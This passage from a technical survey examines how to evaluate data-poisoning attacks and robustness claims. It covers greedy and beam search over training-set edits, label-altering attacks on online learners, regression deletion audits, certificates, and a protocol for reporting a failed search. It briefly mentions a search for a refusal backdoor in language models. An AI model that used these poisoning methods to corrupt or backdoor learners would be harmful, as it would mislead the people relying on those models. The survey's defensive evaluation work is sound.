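That lead is probably not a real advantage. The attacker could change only three features: the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. All three changes cost $20.30, so a $30 limit already allows every possible attack, and removing the limit should make no difference. Removing it did not change the results for the wider beams. The jump for greedy search more likely comes from some difference in how that test was run or scored.

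The prices also explain why a wider beam helped so little. A limit of $10 allows both of the cheap changes but not a new card, while a limit of $30 allows everything. At these limits, the attacker never has to give up one change to afford another. A limit of exactly $20 would be a harder test. If only a new card would fool the classifier, but changing the device looked better per dollar, greedy search would spend $0.10 on the device and have too little left for the card.

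Kireev and colleagues also compared the cost of each greedy attack with that of the cheapest possible attack, found by exploring combinations in order of cost. In the median case, the greedy attack cost no more than the cheapest one, and on average it cost 1.8 times as much. But a few greedy attacks cost over 100 times as much. Greedy search is therefore good enough for estimating the typical cost of an attack, but it can badly overestimate the cost of attacking a particular record.

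The search probably did well largely because the problem is smooth. The classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, so the search can measure progress before the answer changes. In logistic regression, one of the three types of model, each feature adds an amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to an answer) that doesn't depend on the other features. On that scale, the gain from changing several features together is exactly the sum of the separate gains. The prices are additive too, so making two changes together never costs less than making them separately. The search could also change the same feature again, which let it correct a poor choice of value.

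These conditions may not hold in larger problems. Kireev and colleagues left their loan data out of the beam comparison to save computation, although the attacker can change 28 of its features, which allows many more combinations.

Later work on training data also suggests that a graded score helps, as it did in Muhamed and colleagues' greedy search for the refusal backdoor.

### Online learners: looking one step ahead

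Greedy search can also be short-sighted over time. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied a model that updates its weights after every batch of a data stream, while an attacker alters the labels in each batch. The attacker wants the model to imitate a target model of its choice. For each batch, it chooses a number a that mixes the two labels:

altered label = (1 − a) × clean label + a × target's label.

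The attacker tries to keep the sum of two penalties low over the long run. One grows with a², and the other grows with the squared difference between the learner's predictions and the target's.

The greedy attacker uses only the current batch and the learner's next update. Margiotta and colleagues compared it with a clairvoyant attacker that has access to every future batch. On two simple models, a linear regression and a perceptron, the greedy attacker did only slightly worse over the long run. They couldn't compute the clairvoyant attack for a small neural network, so the experiments don't show how much worse greedy search is on that model.

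The greedy attacker did well partly because its score accounted for effects beyond the next update. One altered batch hardly moves the learner, but the effect lasts for many updates. Margiotta and colleagues therefore multiplied the cost after the next update by a weight, which they tuned in simulations. For the linear model, the theoretical value of this weight is the number of input features divided by the learning rate, or 50 in their experiments.

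In their equations, the effect of the greedy attack depends heavily on this weight. Let C be the penalty for altering labels. With very large batches, the best attack moves the linear learner a fraction 1/(C + 1) of the way from the clean model to the target. A greedy attack with a weight of 50 moves it just as far, but one with a weight of 1 moves it only 1/(50C + 1) of the way.

Suppose C = 0.5 and the target always gives the opposite answer to the clean model. The best attack moves the learner 67% of the way to the target, which is past halfway, so the learner gets every answer wrong. The greedy attack with a weight of 1 moves it only 4% of the way and causes no errors. An evaluator who used that greedy attack would conclude that the learner was robust, although an attacker who looked further ahead could reduce its accuracy to zero.

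Accuracy alone would be a poor guide for this attacker because, in the large-batch case, it stays at 100% until the learner is halfway to the target. The squared difference between predictions changes as soon as the learner starts to move, so the attacker can use it from the first batch.

The online attacker also has an advantage over one limited to k edits of a fixed training set. It can alter every batch if it accepts the penalty for doing so, and the effect of a poor choice fades as the learner continues to train. With a fixed training set, a wasted edit permanently uses up part of the budget.

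Margiotta and colleagues also attacked image classifiers, including a standard network called ResNet18, in tasks such as telling cats from dogs. Greedy attacks made accuracy collapse once the penalty for altering labels was low enough. This shows that one-step attacks can do serious damage to larger models, but the tests had no clairvoyant attacker for comparison, so they don't show how close that damage is to the worst case.

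## What a failed search shows about robustness

An evaluator who has searched for damaging corruptions and found none will want to conclude that the learner is robust. That follows only if four other statements are true:

- The candidate pool contains the edits that would do harm.
- The search would have found a harmful combination of those edits.
- The damage score registers the harm that matters in practice.
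- A real adversary can't corrupt more than k examples.

Running the search does not check any of these. If each is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four are true.

### How each assumption can fail

No finite pool can include every possible text edit, and on the SyGuS country-name task the smaller pool missed the attack. The evaluator can enlarge the pool until the result stops changing, but this won't reveal a kind of harmful edit she never considered, such as the errors in other groups' rows that SubPop leaves out.

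Even if every edit is in the pool, the search can miss the dangerous combination. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) built two nearly identical regressions. In one, a yes/no variable equals 1 for about 1% of the points, and deleting any 158 points leaves the sign of the main coefficient unchanged. In the other, they slightly altered this variable's values for the remaining points, which made a small set of deletions enough to flip the sign. One-pass ranking and greedy deletion both missed this small set and found only much larger ones. They explain that most fast methods give similar answers for similar data sets, so these methods can't distinguish the two regressions.

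The damage score can miss rare harm. Suppose a corrupted program cuts off the end of an account number only if the number contains a letter, as 1% of them do. A test on ten held-out payments would miss this 90% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 300 payments for a 95% chance of including such a number. An adversary who wanted to avoid notice might choose this kind of damage.

A search can also fail because it optimises the wrong score. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a case from test-time attacks. Some defences add dummy classes to a classifier. A standard attack alters an input until any class other than the right one scores highest, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. This counts as a success under the attack's own score but does the defender no harm. Because the attack never aims for a harmful input, evaluators severely overestimate the robustness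 of these defences.

The budget describes the adversary, so experiments on the learner cannot determine it. A co-editor of a shared workbook can change every row, so a budget of two edits assumes the owner would notice more than two changes. Being wrong by one edit can matter a great deal, as it would on the five-row SyGuS tasks, where the third edit caused all the damage.

### What a failed search does to the odds

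The detection rate, d, is the share of vulnerable learners on which a search finds an attack. Let v be the probability, before the search, that this learner is vulnerable. The search can't raise a false alarm if the evaluator retrains on each corrupted set that it returns and confirms the damage. It therefore comes back empty on every robust learner and on a share 1 − d of the vulnerable ones, so that

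probability of being vulnerable after a failed search = v(1 − d) / (v(1 − d) + 1 − v).

Suppose that 100 of 200 learners are vulnerable and the search detects 90% of the vulnerable ones. The 10 it misses and the 100 robust learners all pass, so about 9% of the 110 that pass are vulnerable.

| Detection rate | Vulnerable, if 10% before | If 50% before | If 90% before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
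| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

If a search that detects 90% of weaknesses finds none, that is reassuring when the learner was as likely to be robust as not. It is much less reassuring when the evaluator had good reason to expect a weakness, for instance because the learner has only five or six training examples and therefore little protection against corruption.

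Greedy search found none of the 60 two-edit attacks on Si and Zhang's constructed tasks, so its failure there did not distinguish vulnerable tasks from robust ones. If the tasks were independent, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 5% at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, a failed search would lower a 50% probability that a task is vulnerable only to 49%. Si and Zhang call a failed greedy attack "weak evidence" of robustness, but on these tasks it was almost no evidence.

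The same greedy search found all 30 attacks that needed only one edit, but this 100% detection rate does not show that the search can rule out two-edit attacks. A detection rate applies only to the kind of weakness on which it was measured. It can also fall as the problem grows, as in the earlier calculation for a beam of width 32 on three-edit attacks.

A second search helps if it fails on different learners than the first. Two searches that each detect 70% of vulnerable learners together miss 9% if their failures are independent, but 30% if they fail on the same learners. Repeating a greedy search with new random tie-breaks therefore helps on a score plateau, but not when every run takes the same misleading first step.

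Researchers have begun to evaluate how well test-time attacks work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that unreliable attacks create a false sense of security, and introduces AttackBench, which ranks gradient-based attacks by effectiveness and efficiency.

### Attacks and certificates as two bounds

A certificate limits how much damage the search could have missed. If the best attack found does damage a, and a certificate proves that no corruption within the budget does more than c, then

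a ≤ D(k) ≤ c.

The evaluator knows only that the worst-case drop in accuracy lies between a and c. After a failed search, a is zero, and without a certificate, c can be as high as the learner's clean accuracy.

People who check regressions usually ask instead how many deletions it takes to flip the sign of a coefficient. An attack now gives an upper bound on the answer, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, an attack that works with 110 deletions proves that at most 110 are necessary. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two bounds for 14 regressions from three economics studies. The table shows four of these, with the attack figures from greedy deletion.

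| Regression | Data points | Deletions needed: at least (certificate) | At most (greedy attack) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers, narrowest gap | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, widest gap | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon health insurance, one health outcome | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |
| Growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |

In the top row the two bounds meet, so the true number is exactly five and greedy search could not have found a smaller set. In the bottom row, the true number could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.8% of the data. A better attack might find a set of 40, or a better certificate might rule out every set smaller than 100. We can't tell from the bounds alone which of the two methods is further from the true number.

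The greedy figure is easy to misread without the certificate column. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) criticises the practice of treating the number of deletions a heuristic needed as the minimum. Calling a synthesizer robust because greedy search failed is the same mistake.

### How loose a certificate can be

Certificates for neural networks can leave a much wider gap. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a certificate alongside ordinary training, usually in less than twice the normal training time.

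1. Give every parameter of the model a lower and an upper limit, both equal to its starting value.
2. For each batch of data, work out the largest and smallest step that each parameter could take if the adversary had poisoned up to n examples in this batch and in every earlier one.
3. Widen the limits by those steps and go on to the next batch.
4. After training, find the worst prediction that any parameter values within the limits could produce.

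No attack within the budget can push a parameter outside its limits, so the result is a valid upper bound on the damage. But the method picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real adversary has to pick one set for all of them. Suppose poisoning one example can raise the first of two parameters by 3, and poisoning another can raise the second by 3. An adversary with a budget of one can do only one of these, but the limits allow both at once. If the model's output is the sum of the two parameters, the certificate bounds the increase at 6 when the true maximum is 3.

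The excess grows with each batch because each step starts from limits that are already too wide. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say that useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Their budget also applies to each batch, so over 100 batches a certificate for n = 5 must cover an adversary who poisons up to 500 examples, which is far stronger than one who may edit five in total.

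Simple attacks on a model of household electricity use moved its parameters only slightly from their normal course, while the certified bounds covered a much larger region. Part of that gap may be due to the attacks, which poisoned randomly chosen examples. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from a weak search.

Sosnin and colleagues report that methods of this type certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting where they tested their 2026 mixed-integer program. This guarantee is worthless because every classifier has an accuracy of at least 0%. They attribute the result to their data sets, which were smaller than those in earlier tests of these methods. When a search finds nothing and the certificate guarantees almost nothing, there is little evidence either way about whether the learner is robust.

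The mixed-integer program produces both bounds on the worst-case damage in the same run. Every corrupted training set the solver finds is an attack, which gives a lower bound, and the highest damage it has not yet ruled out is a certificate, which gives an upper bound. An evaluator who stops the solver early still gets a valid range. She can also start it from the best result of a greedy or beam search.

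Changing the learner is another way to get a tighter certificate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's voting defence always certified at least as much accuracy against label flips as the 2024 method. However, that defence used 3,000 classifiers, and its certificate covers their vote rather than the single model the evaluator set out to test.

### A protocol for reporting a failed search

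A certificate is often unavailable or too loose to help, but the evaluator can still make a failed search informative by measuring how well the search works and stating its limits.

1. **Fix the threat before searching.** Decide which rows the adversary can reach, which kinds of edit are possible and how many. If the budget counts edits per batch or votes in an ensemble, convert it into training examples.

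2. **Search small instances exhaustively.** Cut the training set or the pool down until every combination is affordable, then run the cheaper search on the same instances and count what it misses. The exhaustive scores can be reused to test other beam widths and tie-breaking rules without more retraining.

3. **Plant attacks that need several edits.** For a synthesizer, the evaluator can build tasks with a margin of 3, which two edits always break. For a regression, she can add a tight clump of points that matter only together. If the search finds all of 29 planted attacks, its detection rate on such attacks is at least 90% with 95% confidence. If it misses one, she needs 46 to make the same claim.

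4. **Vary the beam width and the budget.** Report the most damaging corruption from any run, because a wider beam can find less. Keep the pool the same at every budget, and don't stop raising the budget just because one extra edit added no damage.

5. **Say how the search handles ties.** Report the tie-breaking rule, whether the search stops when no edit improves the score, and how many of the first edits had the same score. If nearly all of them tied, switch to a score that registers partial progress or break ties at random over many runs.

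6. **Report the size of the pool and test a larger one.** Even if a larger pool is affordable only at a budget of one edit, it may reveal a weakness that the smaller pool hid.

7. **Run random controls from the same pool.** They should make the same number of edits and use as many retrainings as the search. The evaluator should record the worst draw as well as the average. If random draws find an attack that the search missed, something is wrong with the search.

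8. **Limit the conclusion to what the search covered.** Write "no attack found within this pool and budget", followed by the search method and its detection rate.

Si and Zhang also ask evaluators to report how they split the data and how many tasks the results cover. For instance, a reader who saw only their attack rate on Playgol would assume it described the whole collection.

Planted attacks show only whether the search works on attacks like them. If the evaluator designs the attacks and also puts the necessary edits in the pool, she learns nothing about whether the pool is complete. A colleague who hasn't seen the pool could design some of the attacks, so that a miss might reveal either a weak search or an incomplete pool. Planted attacks may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, which is one reason to use several kinds.

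The extra work is often modest. For 100 rows with three replacements each and a budget of three, 30 greedy searches take 26,730 retrainings, less than 1% of the 4.4 million that one exhaustive search would need. For language models, where one greedy search can take thousands of fine-tuning runs, an evaluator might have to measure detection on a smaller model, and the detection rate may not carry over to the larger one. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues more generally that robustness is harder to define and evaluate for language models than for earlier classifiers, and that loose evaluations had already slowed progress on much simpler problems.

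### Is exact search affordable?

Exhaustive search is infeasible for most real training sets. The protocol requires it only on small instances, to check the faster search. Some problems have a structure that makes an exact answer quick to compute, as Konrad and Kuschnig showed for a single slope.

Some greedy methods are exact. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* gives greedy algorithms that find the smallest set of deletions for two common designs and handle millions of points. One design compares a treated group with an untreated group, so the coefficient is the difference between their average outcomes. For any split of the deletions between the groups, deleting the highest treated outcomes and the lowest untreated outcomes lowers the coefficient the most. With k deletions, there are only k + 1 splits to compare. The objection to greedy search therefore applies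 only where nobody has proved or measured that it works.

### Would a real adversary search any better?

An evaluator might argue that the attacks greedy search misses don't matter if real adversaries also use greedy search. Many attackers are probably less thorough than the attacker in a white-box test, and few can retrain the learner thousands of times. A search with the same restrictions gives a better estimate of the risk from such attackers, as long as the evaluator reports those restrictions.

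An attacker's greedy search may succeed where the evaluator's failed. On the place-name task, greedy search with random tie-breaks succeeds about one time in three, so an evaluator who runs it once will probably find nothing. If ten attackers each run it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. An attacker can also use a better score, or skip the search and copy a rival program's outputs.

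### Are worst cases too unusual to matter?

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, give the best evidence that a worst case can mislead. They prove that if the points are independent, extreme values are rare and the explanatory variables are not nearly redundant, the largest shift that k deletions can cause in an ordinary regression shrinks towards zero as the data set grows, provided that k becomes a negligible share of it. If k stays a fixed share of the data, regression is not robust even when the data are ideal. We therefore learn little about a particular study from finding that deleting a large fraction of its points can flip the sign of an estimate.

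They then asked why some published results were so fragile. In the cash-transfer data, many of the points an attack selected had outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and a few were more than 20 above it. In the study of growth figures, the selected points came from just a few countries and years. With Huber regression, which limits the influence of points far from the fitted line, flipping the sign on the cash-transfer data took roughly two to six times as many deletions. The Huber estimates were also close to the original ones, so the study's conclusion may well be right even though deleting a few households could flip the sign of the original estimate.

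This changes how an evaluator should interpret a successful attack, but it doesn't make a failed one more informative. The higher deletion counts for Huber regression also depend on the search used, because a better search might flip the sign with fewer deletions.

How much an unusual worst case matters depends on who might corrupt the data. On tasks like those in Playgol, a data owner worried only about typing mistakes can use the 1% rate for random typos, while one who suspects a hostile co-editor should plan for at least the 5.7% rate for chosen edits.
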